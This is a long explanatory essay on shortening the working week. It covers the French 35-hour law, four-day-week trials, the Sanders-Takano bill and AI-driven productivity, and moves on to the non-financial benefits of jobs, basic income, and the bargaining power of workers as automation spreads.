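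The number of jobs at the larger firms didn't change compared with the smaller ones. To separate the shorter week from the tax cuts, Carry and colleagues used differences between firms. The cut in hours fully affected firms where nearly everyone worked full time, but barely affected firms full of part-timers. The tax cuts were large for firms with many low-paid workers and small for firms with well-paid ones. The right-hand column below shows Carry and colleagues' estimates for a shorter week without any tax relief. The job figure comes from the October paper, and the other two in that column from slides they presented in July.

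| Effect of the law on covered firms | With the tax cuts | Shorter week alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | no change | −3.8% |
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added | −1% | −1.6% |

The 3.8% job loss is an average over all the firms the law covered, but only about 35% of them switched because of it. Dividing 3.8% by 0.35 gives a loss of about 11% of jobs at a firm that switched without tax relief. That estimate is probably too high, because the same calculation turns the two-hour fall in the average working week into 5.7 hours, when the law required only four. The deadline must therefore have changed some working weeks in other ways too, such as by making part-time work more common.

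Hourly wages rose by only 2.1% on average at the covered firms. Employers had held back pay rises between the announcement and the deadline, so workers had already given up some pay in exchange for more free time. The tax cuts offset about 60% of this increase, so an hour of labour cost employers less than 1% more.

Value added, a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys in, fell 1% while hours fell 6%, so each hour produced about 5% more. Part of this gain came from a more skilled workforce. *France's shorter working week raised productivity without adding jobs at firms* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, after allowing for that, total factor productivity (how efficiently a firm uses its labour and capital together) rose 2%. The workers' surveys that Carry and colleagues use point to reorganisation and more intense work as possible reasons, so some people may have gained days off but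 found their working days more tiring.

Managers and professionals, about a tenth of the workforce, benefited from the law. They mostly got longer holidays, and firms hired more of them. *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (Roussille, Carry and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the research, finds that the extra managers fully made up for the missing hours and that managers' earnings held steady. Lower-skilled workers lost jobs and earnings. About 70% of the lost output came out of their total wages and 30% out of profits.

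The subsidy was also expensive. Each job it saved cost the government 63% of a year's gross wage, or about €15,750 for a job that paid €25,000. The net cost was lower, because someone who keeps a job pays taxes and doesn't claim unemployment benefit.

The comparison has to stop in 2001, just before the smaller firms reached their deadline, so it leaves out any jobs that took longer to appear. It would also leave out jobs at new firms. Carry and colleagues checked for jobs at new firms by comparing local areas where the law covered a larger or smaller share of workers, and the employment results were consistent with those for firms.

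### Earlier research on the same question

French government researchers once credited the 35-hour week with about 350,000 new jobs between 1998 and 2002. Their estimate relied heavily on firms that had switched early. Many of those firms had volunteered, and in the first phase they had to promise to hire 6% more staff in return for tax cuts. Their hiring is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a law applies to everyone.

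Later studies found smaller effects or none. In a 2008 study, Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared workers at large and small firms and found no rise in total employment, though more people moved from large firms to small ones or took a second job. In 2009, Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. For historical reasons the region has two more public holidays, which employers could count towards the reduction, so they shortened the week by less. Employment there did about as well as elsewhere. Both results are consistent with the newer study, which found no net effect because two effects cancelled out.

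France had also cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, without a comparable subsidy. Estimates of the resulting job losses range from 2% to 4%. Workers on the minimum wage suffered most because employers couldn't reduce their monthly pay. Kramarz, Cahuc and colleagues conclude in *The Two French Work-Sharing Experiments* that sharing out work this way fails unless the government subsidises wages.

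The pattern extends beyond France. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) covers five national reforms in Europe between 1995 and 2007. In the industries most affected, hours fell and hourly wages rose, but employment didn't increase.

### Four-day weeks that companies chose

The modern four-day week began at Perpetual Guardian, a New Zealand finance company whose founder, Andrew Barnes, tried it for eight weeks in 2018. Staff worked 32 hours for full pay, provided they got as much done as before. ZNetwork calls the result a "costless worktime reduction" because the company paid the same wages for the same output. Campaigners later named the arrangement 100-80-100, meaning 100% of the pay for 80% of the time and 100% of the output.

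The best-known trial of a four-day week appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed nearly 2,900 employees at 141 companies in six countries for six months, along with about 300 people at companies that kept the five-day week. The trial companies first spent two months cutting pointless meetings and reorganising work. Allwork.Space (2025) reports that 67% of participants felt less burned out afterwards, 41% had better mental health and 38% slept better. People whose hours fell by eight or more a week improved most, which makes it more likely that the free time was the cause. More than 90% of the trial companies kept the four-day week.

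Schor's wider sample covers 245 organisations and about 8,700 employees, over half of them in Britain and the United States, according to Goldberg (2025). Meeropol reports that the companies rated their trials at 8.2 out of 10 on average, that only 20 had given up after a year, and that 13% of the employees said no amount of money would get them back to a five-day week.

Actual hours fell by less than the term "four-day week" implies. In an earlier report from the campaign group 4 Day Week Global, people went from working about 38 hours a week to 33, a cut of 13% (Fortune, 2023). To keep output level, they still had to produce 15% more per hour, three times the gain in France.

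### What volunteers can't show

Companies choose whether to join these trials, and the ones that expect to lose money stay out. Suppose that at 20 firms out of 100, staff waste enough time that they could fit five days' work into four, while output at the other 80 would fall by 15%. If only the 20 volunteer, the trial will show no loss, but a law covering all 100 firms would cut output by an average of 12%. The control group in the 2025 paper helps rule out a general change in mood over those six months as the cause of the results, but employers still decided which group their staff were in.

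A lot of working time may well be wasted and recoverable. In Schawbel's 2018 survey, described in Fortune (2026), 45% of workers believed they could finish their tasks in five hours a day if they weren't interrupted. But how much time can be recovered also depends on the job. An office worker can skip a meeting, while a bus driver who works a day less leaves a bus in the depot. Meeropol, who admires Schor's research, doubts that an assembly line could run five days a week without more staff if each worker worked only four.

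The results for output are also weaker than those for well-being. Questionnaires are better suited to measuring exhaustion than a company's output. Allwork.Space notes that the 2025 study didn't measure productivity, though over half of the workers felt more productive. The workers also knew that the experiment might end if output fell, which gave them a reason to rate their productivity generously. *Working time reduction and its impact on productivity* (2026), a wider review from the EU agency Eurofound, covers 75 studies, only 45 of which include even an inferred measure of productivity.

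Companies' decisions to keep the four-day week are better evidence than the questionnaires, because a firm that was losing money on it would probably stop. Managers may hesitate to take away a day off that staff love, but it is hard to explain why 90% of firms kept the policy if output had collapsed. This suggests that the four-day week works at many of the firms that choose it.

Other firms have been slow to follow. The World Economic Forum (2025) says that momentum slowed after the trials of 2022 and 2023, although almost 11% of British workers reported a four-day week in 2025. That figure may include people who are paid for only four days or who work their old hours over four days. Companies that do offer shorter hours at full pay can also withdraw them. Staff at the fundraising website Kickstarter went on strike in 2025 to defend their four-day week, and Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to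 A.I.?* quotes the contract, which makes the 32-hour week depend on "still achieving 100 percent productivity".

### Iceland and Germany: hours by agreement

Collective agreements can cover more workers than one company's policy, and unions can adapt them to an industry. Iceland's began with a public-sector trial in 2015, in which about 2,500 people in offices, nurseries and hospitals went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 on full pay. The idea then spread to private employers, according to New Labor Forum. By 2021, new agreements had given 86% of the workforce either shorter hours or the right to negotiate them.

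Iceland's agreements cut the working week by about 65 minutes in the public sector and 35 minutes in the private sector, with larger cuts for some shift workers, as Anthony Veal, an Australian researcher on leisure, pointed out in 2021. Newspapers wrongly reported the agreements as a national four-day week. Hospitals couldn't make up the lost hours by holding fewer meetings, so the state had to pay for extra staff. Iceland is good evidence that unions can negotiate a small reduction for nearly everyone, and that other staff have to cover the hours shift workers no longer work.

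German metalworkers have gone further. Their union, IG Metall, struck for seven weeks in 1984 and reached a 35-hour week in 1995. Its 2018 agreement gave parents, carers and shift workers a choice between a bonus of 27.5% of a month's pay and eight more days off, and over 200,000 chose the days. This is stronger evidence that people want free time than a survey that promises them full pay, since these workers gave up money for it. (The terms were generous, though. The bonus was worth about six days' pay.)

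*Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) combines evidence on the hours Germans work and want to work with a model of labour supply. It estimates that the best length for the German working week is 37 hours, and that a cap at that level would bring a gain worth 0.6% to 1.2% of national income. Workers with degrees and high incomes would gain most.

### Laws and bills since 2023

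Carry and colleagues list eleven countries that have shortened the legal working week without cutting pay since 1983. Only France and Belgium gave employers a payroll tax cut in return. The table also includes current proposals and shows how each change affects hourly pay.

| | Weekly hours | Rise in hourly pay | Years of 2% growth to cover it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 39 → 35 | 11.4% | 5.5 | law, in force from 2000 |
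| Chile | 45 → 40 | 12.5% | 6 | law of 2023, in steps to 2028 |
| Mexico | 48 → 40 | 20% | 9 | reform of 2026, in steps to 2030 |
| Spain | 40 → 37.5 | 6.7% | 3 | blocked in 2025 |
| Brazil | 44 → 40 or 36 | 10% or 22% | 5 or 10 | pending in July 2026 |
| United States | 40 → 32 | 25% | 11 | bill |

Chile cut its legal working week from 45 hours to 44 in 2024 and 42 in April 2026, and will reach 40 in April 2028. If weekly pay stays the same, this raises hourly pay by 12.5%, or about 2.4% a year over five years, so employers can cover much of it by giving smaller pay rises. Mexico plans to cut two hours a year from 2027, which would raise hourly pay by 4.7% a year in a country where output per hour has grown very slowly for decades. More than half of Mexican workers also have informal jobs, where employers tend to ignore the legal week.

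Conservative and Catalan nationalist parties voted down Spain's bill in September 2025, although it would have made the smallest change in the table. They did so partly because small firms objected to the cost and the government hadn't offered enough to offset it. In Brazil, the campaign is mainly against the common schedule of six days on and one day off, and the competing proposals differ in how many working hours they would allow.

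In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano had first put forward in 2021. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard*, quotes Sanders as saying that a 32-hour week "is not a radical idea". The bill would lower the number of weekly hours after which covered workers earn overtime, starting at least six months after it became law and reaching 32 hours after four years. Longer weeks would still be legal. Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*, reports that employers couldn't cut those workers' weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

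A worker paid $1,000 for a 40-hour week would therefore get $1,000 for 32 hours, or $31.25 an hour. If the employer still wanted 40 hours, the last eight would cost $46.88 each and the week would cost $1,375. The bill would also require overtime pay after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. Federal law currently has no daily threshold for overtime, so a nurse who works three twelve-hour shifts in a week gets no overtime pay. Under the bill, 12 of those 36 hours would be overtime.

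To reach 32 hours in four years, hourly pay would have to rise by about 5.7% a year on top of any increase in weekly pay. American productivity would have to grow two or three times as fast as usual to cover that. As Sataua describes it, the bill has no equivalent of the French tax cuts. If employers responded as French ones did, some lower-paid workers would lose their jobs.

### Could AI pay for the shorter week?

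Sanders and Takano expect AI to make workers productive enough for shorter hours. Sataua cites a 2026 paper for the Political Economy Research Institute in Massachusetts, in which Schor estimates that AI could let 35 million American workers, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade.

Those numbers predate 2026. Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) published the same 35 million and 28% in a report for Autonomy, a British think tank that campaigns for shorter hours. According to Euronews (2023), the British edition of their forecast assumes that AI raises productivity by 1.5% a year, a figure taken from Goldman Sachs. That compounds to 16% over ten years. A 32-hour week requires a 25% gain, so the average worker would fall short, and the 28% must be people whose jobs language models help most.

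The American percentages are inconsistent too. If 35 million is 28% of the workforce, the workforce is 125 million. But the report says that 128 million workers, or 71%, could cut their hours by at least a tenth, which implies a workforce of 180 million. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, and 35 million is about 22% of them.

The productivity assumption may now be too low, since AI can do far more than it could in 2023. The larger problem is that the estimate assumes workers receive the entire gain and take all of it as time off. If they took only a fifth of it as time off, as they have in the long run, a 16% gain would shorten a 40-hour week by a little over an hour. Garcia and colleagues are open about this. They describe what employers could do, and Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions* notes that it would take "concerted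 political action". Their forecast is best read as a calculation of how far a country could shorten the working week, and it does not support the emergence view.

Language models help lawyers and programmers more than cleaners, so if the working week shrank wherever AI raised output, it would shrink first for people with good jobs. The French law also favoured managers, and the voluntary trials suit offices. A national law avoids some of this by giving everyone covered the same threshold, but employers of cleaners and carers then face the full 25% without much help from AI.

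### Do shorter hours share out the work?

France gained no full-time jobs by shortening its working hours. It should have gained up to 11.4% if the country needed a fixed number of hours of work, because more people would have been needed to cover them. But the number of hours wasn't fixed. An hour of work became more expensive, employers bought fewer hours, and people did more in each.

Shorter hours can fail to create jobs even when employers don't have to raise hourly wages. Between 1997 and 2000, Quebec lowered its standard week from 44 hours to 40 without requiring employers to make up the lost pay. Mikal Skuterud found in 2007 that long weeks became much less common but that employment didn't grow. Employers apparently find it hard to cover a few hours cut from each of ten people by hiring an eleventh. Carry (2026), in *The Effects of the Legal Minimum Working Time*, reaches a similar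 conclusion from the opposite kind of law, the minimum week of 24 hours that France set in 2014. Firms replaced women in short part-time jobs with men who worked longer hours, but they didn't replace all the hours, and total employment fell by 1.4%.

Portugal is a partial exception. It cut the working week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996, and Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours found that the workers affected became less likely to lose their jobs. Keeping people in work may be a more realistic aim than creating new jobs. Germany's short-time work scheme keeps people in work during recessions by letting firms cut hours instead of staff, while the state replaces part of the lost pay.

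In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (2026), the American economist Dean Baker accepts for the sake of argument that AI might make productivity surge, but says this needn't cause mass job losses because "we can shorten work weeks and work years". The French evidence damages his argument less than it seems to, because France raised the cost of an hour of work before the hour produced more, while Baker is talking about a week that shrinks because each hour already produces more.

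Suppose a company employs 100 people for 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, and AI raises output per hour by 25%. If the company can't sell more, it now needs 3,200 hours of work a week instead of 4,000. It can keep 80 people on 40 hours or all 100 on 32. The table compares its weekly wage bill under current US rules and under the Sanders and Takano bill, with everyone's weekly pay protected.

| | 80 people at 40 hours | 100 people at 32 hours |
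|---|---|---|
| Present rules | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 32-hour threshold | $110,000 | $100,000 |

Under the present rules, the company saves $20,000 a week by dismissing 20 people. Under the bill, dismissing them and giving their hours to the others costs $10,000 a week more than keeping everyone. Health insurance and other costs per head weaken this effect, but would reverse it only if they exceeded $500 a week for each worker. An overtime law can therefore lead employers to respond to a productivity gain by shortening hours when they would otherwise lay people off. Schor made the same point to the Senate in 2025, when she asked why employers would keep people whose work is disappearing.

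The owners pay for this by giving up the $20,000 they would otherwise have saved. To avoid this loss, they can raise prices and produce less, move the work abroad, or buy more machines, because an hour of human work now costs $31.25 instead of $25. Srnicek and Williams would welcome more machines, as they want higher wages to push firms to automate. The law therefore protects the 100 employees from this round of automation but gives the owners more reason to automate again.

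Schor also estimates that the fall in hours between 1870 and 1970 left the economy with a third fewer jobs to replace as machines took over old ones. This assumes the country would have needed the same total hours however long each person worked, but with a longer week people might have produced and bought more. Shorter hours probably absorbed some of the displaced labour, but nothing in the modern studies suggests that they absorbed all of it.

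### Repeated cuts and the end of compulsory work

If one cut in hours works, a country can make another. Each 20% cut requires productivity to rise another 25%, which takes about 11 years at 2% annual growth. Going from 40 hours a week to Keynes's 15 would take about 50 years if people took the whole gain as free time, and about 100 years if they took half of it as higher pay. Much faster growth from AI would shorten both periods.

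Very short working weeks are harder to organise. Someone who needs two hours a week for training, handovers and catching up loses 5% of a 40-hour week but 13% of a 15-hour one. Surgeons and pilots also need regular practice to stay safe. A country might do better to give people time off in larger blocks, such as a year off in every five or an earlier pension. Gorz's lifetime quota of hours would allow this.

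The law would also have to survive changes of government. France still has a legal 35-hour week, but it only sets the point at which overtime begins, usually with a 25% premium. Askenazy's *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* describes how later governments gradually dismantled the original laws. Employers could use more overtime and more flexible schedules, and full-time employees now work well over 35 hours a week on average.

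Even a 15-hour week at full pay leaves people dependent on an employer. In the example of $1,000 a week, each hour would cost the employer $66.67, and someone whose work isn't worth that much to any employer would have neither the job nor the income. With transformative AI, this could be nearly everybody. Repeatedly cutting hours would therefore shorten jobs without creating a post-work economy.

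A dividend would fill that gap and make a shorter week cheaper. A worker who goes from 40 hours to 32 at $25 an hour loses $200 a week. If an automation dividend paid $200 a week, the worker would still have $1,000 and the employer would pay no more per hour, which would remove the main reason for the French job losses. France's tax cuts also offset the cost of shorter hours, but they went to employers and depended on the job. Paying $200 a week to every American adult would be expensive, at about $2.8 trillion a year. But the payment would continue if the job disappeared, and each time a government raised it, people could afford to give up a few more hours.

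## What paid work provides besides income, and the work that still has to be done

A dividend can replace the pay people lose when they work fewer hours, but a job also gives them colleagues, a routine and a place in society. If people need those things and can't get them elsewhere, a country could give everybody a decent income and still fail to meet the social condition for a post-work economy. Somebody also has to nurse the sick, clean the hospital and mend the pipes until machines can do all of that work, even if nobody needs the wage.

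### Jahoda's five benefits of a job

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Great Depression. The villagers suddenly had whole days to themselves, and many of them did very little with this free time, which Jahoda and her colleagues called a "tragic gift".

Jahoda later developed a theory to explain this. People take a job to earn a living, which she called its manifest function. A job also has five latent functions, which are benefits that nobody sets out to provide:

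- Time structure: working hours divide up the day, the week and the year.
- Social contact: people regularly meet others from outside their family.
- Collective purpose: they take part in something useful that is bigger than themselves.
- Status: other people respect someone with a job, almost whatever the job is.
- Activity: goals set by someone else get people to do things.

Jahoda believed that people need all five to stay mentally healthy, and that hobbies and volunteering rarely supply enough of them. The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployed people suffer mainly from a lack of money, which stops them from planning their lives. A basic income would remove most of the harm of unemployment if Fryer is right, but much of it would remain if Jahoda is.

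*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled 106 studies to test Jahoda's theory. The first two columns of the table show how much more of each benefit people with jobs report, in standard deviations. The gap of 0.94 for status means the average person with a job reports more status than about 83% of unemployed people. The last column shows how closely each benefit is associated with mental health when the others are held constant.

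| | Employed compared with unemployed | Employed compared with retired | Separate link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Income | 0.73 | no clear gap | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Jahoda and Fryer both seem to be partly right. Income has the strongest link with mental health, but the links with purpose, time structure and status are nearly as strong. Together, income and Jahoda's five non-financial benefits of work account for 19% of the differences in mental health. These are correlations, and some people lose their jobs because they are already ill.

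Retired people don't fit Jahoda's theory well. They have even less social contact than the unemployed and much less activity than people with jobs, yet most are content. Judging by the table, this may be because contact and activity matter least for mental health, and retired people keep nearly all of their status and income. Homemakers don't differ clearly from people with jobs on any of the six factors. Paul and colleagues suggest that many of them are on parental leave and still feel attached to a job.

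### A job compared with the same amount of cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate the effects of having a job from the effects of the money. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who aren't legally allowed to work there. One group got a two-month job walking around their part of the camp and tallying their neighbours' activities, for about two and a half hours a day on about three days a week. Another group got the same money for answering a weekly survey, and a control group got only a small fee.

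The job raised wellbeing by 0.21 on a standardised index, while the cash raised it by 0.06, an increase that could be due to chance. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. They also felt more valuable to their families, but Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the social side of the job mattered.

The refugees had almost nothing else to do and spent around eight hours of a typical day napping or sitting idle. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result to other places. Still, the job took only seven or eight hours a week, so people may need far less than full-time work to get these benefits.

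Another experiment began in Marienthal in October 2020, when its municipality started offering every long-term unemployed resident a voluntary job tailored to them. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) finds that participants were better off financially and in other ways, though not physically healthier. An earlier version of the paper reports that their wellbeing and sense of status rose before they started work. The prospect of a wage and a recognised position could explain that early improvement, but a daily routine can't.

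### Leaving work by choice

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares several groups of people who have no job or don't need one. The unemployed do worst. When Danish factories closed, the workers' risk of death was 79% higher that year and still 11% higher twenty years later. Denmark has generous benefits, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, though their day-to-day mood is often no worse, probably because they spend more time on things they enjoy.

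In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which many people couldn't retire on. But in one American study, those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which would earn over $200,000 a year at a 4% return. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave or shorten their hours.

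Over 90% of retired Americans say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people into retirement, wellbeing hardly changed for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%. However, research comparing countries with different pension rules finds that early retirement weakens memory and other mental abilities.

People's wellbeing after leaving work depends heavily on whether they chose to leave. Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they had no choice, and their wellbeing falls much as it does in unemployment. Those who chose to retire do better, even when researchers account for health and income. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, the unhappiest were those at home who wanted a job, and they did worse than mothers who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

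### The social norm to work

The clearest evidence on social norms comes from people who, in Chan and colleagues' phrase, retire from unemployment. They still have no job, but nobody expects them to have one anymore. A German study followed unemployed people as they reached pension age and found that they became more satisfied with their lives, though their income and daily routine hardly changed. Across Europe, depression falls by 23% when unemployed people pass the early retirement age.

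Part of this may be relief at no longer having to look for work or deal with the benefits office. A UBI would give people that relief at any age. That may be why Finland's basic income recipients reported less mental strain, though they had no more money than before.

Unemployment hurts people more in countries with a strong norm to work, and it hurts men more than women. In Britain, it hurts less when a person's partner, or many people of the same sex in their region, are also out of work. If most people stopped working, not having a job might become much easier to bear. It would be harder to bear if automation eliminated only some jobs, because those who lost theirs would live among people who were still employed.

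Chan and colleagues conclude that purely financial policies such as UBI fall well short. Their evidence supports this less firmly than they suggest, because they left out the UBI trials. Most unemployed people lack money, choice and social approval at once, so their experience is a poor guide to life on a secure income that everybody gets. Retired people are closer to that situation and mostly do well, but they have had careers. Nobody knows whether a 20-year-old who never expects to have a career would be as content.

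### When should a government encourage work?

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) adds the non-financial benefits of a job to an economic model. Some people in the model enjoy their work so much that they would do it for nothing, so they need no encouragement to work. Others could give up their jobs for a payment smaller than their wage and be no worse off. Korinek and Juelfs think this second group may include the roughly 65% of American employees who told Gallup they weren't engaged in their work.

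A government has a reason to encourage work only when people's own choices leave out some of its benefits. They may ignore benefits to others, such as friendships at work or political stability. They may also misjudge what is good for them, like a lonely man who stays at home though a job would make him happier. In money terms, the best subsidy for an hour of work is:

subsidy = benefit to others + (real benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects)

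Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $3 to other people. It is also worth $5 to the worker, apart from the pay, but the worker expects only $4. The subsidy should be $3 + ($5 − $4) = $4. If the side effects are harmful on balance, the subsidy becomes a tax. For example, commuters cause traffic jams, and people who work long hours to outdo their neighbours make the neighbours feel poorer.

Korinek and Juelfs nevertheless oppose making a basic income conditional on work, because people disagree about what these side benefits are and a work requirement would let some impose their view on others. In the long run, they expect society to find better ways to supply structure, company and meaning, though it might take a new generation to feel at ease without work. Until then, they would support jobs for people who want them. They acknowledge that their long-run expectation is a conjecture.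 Retired people's lack of social contact suggests that clubs and hobbies don't yet replace the workplace.

### Jobs that people keep because they are human

Some jobs might survive even if machines could do them better. Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Such jobs last only if customers can tell a human from a machine and have enough income to pay for human services. Customers also have to keep preferring the human, even if a machine judge would be fairer or a machine driver would kill fewer people.

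The third condition makes nostalgic jobs depend on who owns the machines. In the earlier economy of ten households, automation doubled output to 200 and cut total wages to 20. If all the remaining jobs were nostalgic, people would be spending 10% of their income on human services. Wages would return to their old total of 60 only if people spent 30%. But nearly two thirds of all income goes to the main owner, so most of these jobs would involve serving one rich household. This is close to what Gorz feared, a mass of people running errands for a well-off minority. A dividend would give the other nine households more to spend on each other's services.

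### The case for keeping work central

In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* (Democracy, 2026), Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to President Clinton, rejects the aim of a post-work economy. He thinks people need to contribute and that a great deal of useful work is going undone. Between 8 and 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism or Down syndrome, but only about 1.5 million skilled workers support them. About 8 million pupils attend schools with no counsellor. He wants to use the gains from AI to pay for millions of "double dignity jobs", which give dignity to both the worker and the person helped.

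Sperling calculates that 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each, together with child payments, wage bonuses and help for displaced workers, would cost about $1 trillion a year less than a typical UBI. The jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion. But he uses the UBI's gross cost, so the real saving is smaller, and the UBI may even cost less. Twenty million jobs would also employ only about an eighth of the American workforce. That could be enough if AI displaces a minority of workers, which is the case Sperling has in mind, but not if AI does nearly all the work.

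His claims about public opinion are better supported. Chan and colleagues cite an American poll in which 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Asked about a world where machines do almost all paid work, Americans preferred, by two to one, that support depend on some effort or contribution. So the United States doesn't yet meet the social condition. Sperling would count serious unpaid care as a contribution and even pay for some of it, because looking after a neighbour's disabled child counts as a job but looking after one's own doesn't.

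Post-work writers reply that people can have purpose and company without a wage. Kathi Weeks argues that people can be creative outside work, and Srnicek and Williams point out that a basic income would still let anyone take a job who wanted one. Research on volunteering supports them. Older people who volunteer for as little as one hour a week report better wellbeing, and more than two hours adds little. (Healthier people are also more likely to volunteer, so the true effect is probably smaller.)

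The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty worries instead about society as a whole. In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, he argues that work makes people cooperate with others they wouldn't choose as friends, and that groups held together by something else often exclude outsiders. A club of similar people wouldn't replace that cooperation. But Deranty also counts gardening and playing music as work if they meet a real need, so his argument doesn't require work to be paid either.

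### Who does the necessary work?

The political theorist Alex Gourevitch raises a more basic objection in *Post-Work Socialism* (2022), an essay in the socialist journal Catalyst. A basic income is worth something only if there are goods to buy with it, and people have to produce them. Any one person can therefore have an income without working only if enough others work. If a society of a billion people makes enough basic goods for 800 million, prices rise until the payment no longer covers everyone's needs, and some people have to go back to work.

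Gourevitch lists three ways to get people to work: force (including the threat of poverty), custom and pay. A basic income large enough to live on removes the threat of poverty, and post-work writers also want to weaken the work ethic, so that leaves pay. He thinks wages would have to be extremely high, and that the work would fall to whoever happened to want the money most. Everyone else would form what he calls an "arbitrary class of idlers". A rich country could import what it needs, but then people abroad would be doing its work.

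Whether high pay is affordable depends on how much work is left. In the earlier example, 100 people worked a total of 4,000 hours a week at $25 an hour. Suppose machines take over part of that work at no cost, output stays the same, and the remaining work pays double. The last column shows how much of the saving is left for a weekly payment to everybody.

| Work that machines do | Hours left for people | Wages saved | Extra cost of double pay | Left over per person |
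|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,400 | $40,000 | $60,000 | −$200 |
| 60% | 1,600 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $200 |
| 80% | 800 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $600 |
| 95% | 200 | $95,000 | $5,000 | $900 |

Gourevitch's objection is therefore strong while people still do most of the work, but it weakens as machines do more. When machines do less than half of the work, double pay costs more than they save. When they do 80%, the country can afford both double pay and a payment of $600 a week.

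Nobody knows whether double pay would be enough. Lottery winners were more likely to stay in jobs they found rewarding, so dull or exhausting jobs would probably need the largest raises. According to Sperling, about 40% of US workers who support people with learning disabilities already leave within a year, though most of them presumably need the wage. Korinek and Juelfs's model can't show whether double pay would be enough, because it adds all human work together, so an extra hour from a lawyer can make up for a cleaner who stops working.

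The complaint that pay would distribute the work arbitrarily is less convincing, because the worst jobs now go mostly to people who can't afford to refuse them. A society that had to pay cleaners well because they could refuse the work would arguably be fairer.

Gourevitch would prefer everyone to do a share of the necessary work out of a sense of duty. With 800 hours of work left, each person would do eight hours a week. Sharing the work this way would suit cleaning but not surgery, and if the duty became compulsory, the result wouldn't be a post-work economy.

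### How much of this automation answers

Gourevitch gives four reasons why machines won't remove the problem. Machines can't fully take over education, health care and child care. It might be possible to automate construction and farming, but not soon. Automation also creates new tasks for people, and somebody has to maintain the machines.

New tasks and maintenance need people only as long as machines can't do them, so transformative AI would end that need. Care and teaching are harder to judge, because many people may want a human even when a machine is competent. That preference would make them nostalgic jobs, which some people would like to do anyway.

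The order in which jobs disappear may be a bigger difficulty. Growiec and colleagues expect robots to arrive later than software, so AI could replace much office work while cleaning, repair and personal care still need people. A government might by then be able to pay everyone a living income, which would give the workers it most needed the most reason to quit. Much of the necessary work is also unpaid housework and care, so wages don't determine who does it.

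### What a design needs besides money

A government could introduce a living income in steps and check at each step whether hospitals, care homes and repair firms can still fill their vacancies. If they can't, it could raise pay or shorten shifts in those jobs before the next step. This would be slower than paying everyone a full income at once, but the government would learn how much necessary work costs when people are free to refuse it.

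People also need some choice about when they leave their jobs. In a shrinking occupation, a government could offer early pensions to volunteers before employers start dismissing people. Besides an income, a pension gives retirees the status that unemployed people lack. Those who want to keep working could have part-time jobs like the ones in Marienthal, and a few hours a week might be enough.

If the same government supplies both the income and the jobs, people become very dependent on it. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees. But after oil prices fell in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies and often answered protests with repression, as Chan and colleagues describe. Clubs, charities and cooperatives that aren't funded entirely by the state would give people another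 source of support.

The norm that people should work is the hardest part to design for. If it weakens, people without jobs will be happier, but fewer people may feel they ought to do the night shift in a care home. Sperling's idea of respecting any serious contribution, paid or unpaid, could ease this conflict, as long as people's income didn't depend on an official's opinion of what they contribute.

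## Who would design the transition, and when it would have to start

A government could bring in a living income while it still needs most people to work, or wait until machines do most of the work. Waiting would show how far automation goes, which nobody knows yet. But by then, people who live on wages may have much less power over employers and governments than they have today.

### Bargaining while labour is still needed

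When workers strike, their employer loses money until the two sides settle. If machines can do the same work for less, a strike costs the employer little.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from employers to states. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly to get skilled workers and willing soldiers. AI could remove states' need for their citizens without anybody seizing power. In the earlier economy of ten households, wages supplied 82% of tax revenue before automation and 25% afterwards, so the government had much less to lose if its workers did badly.

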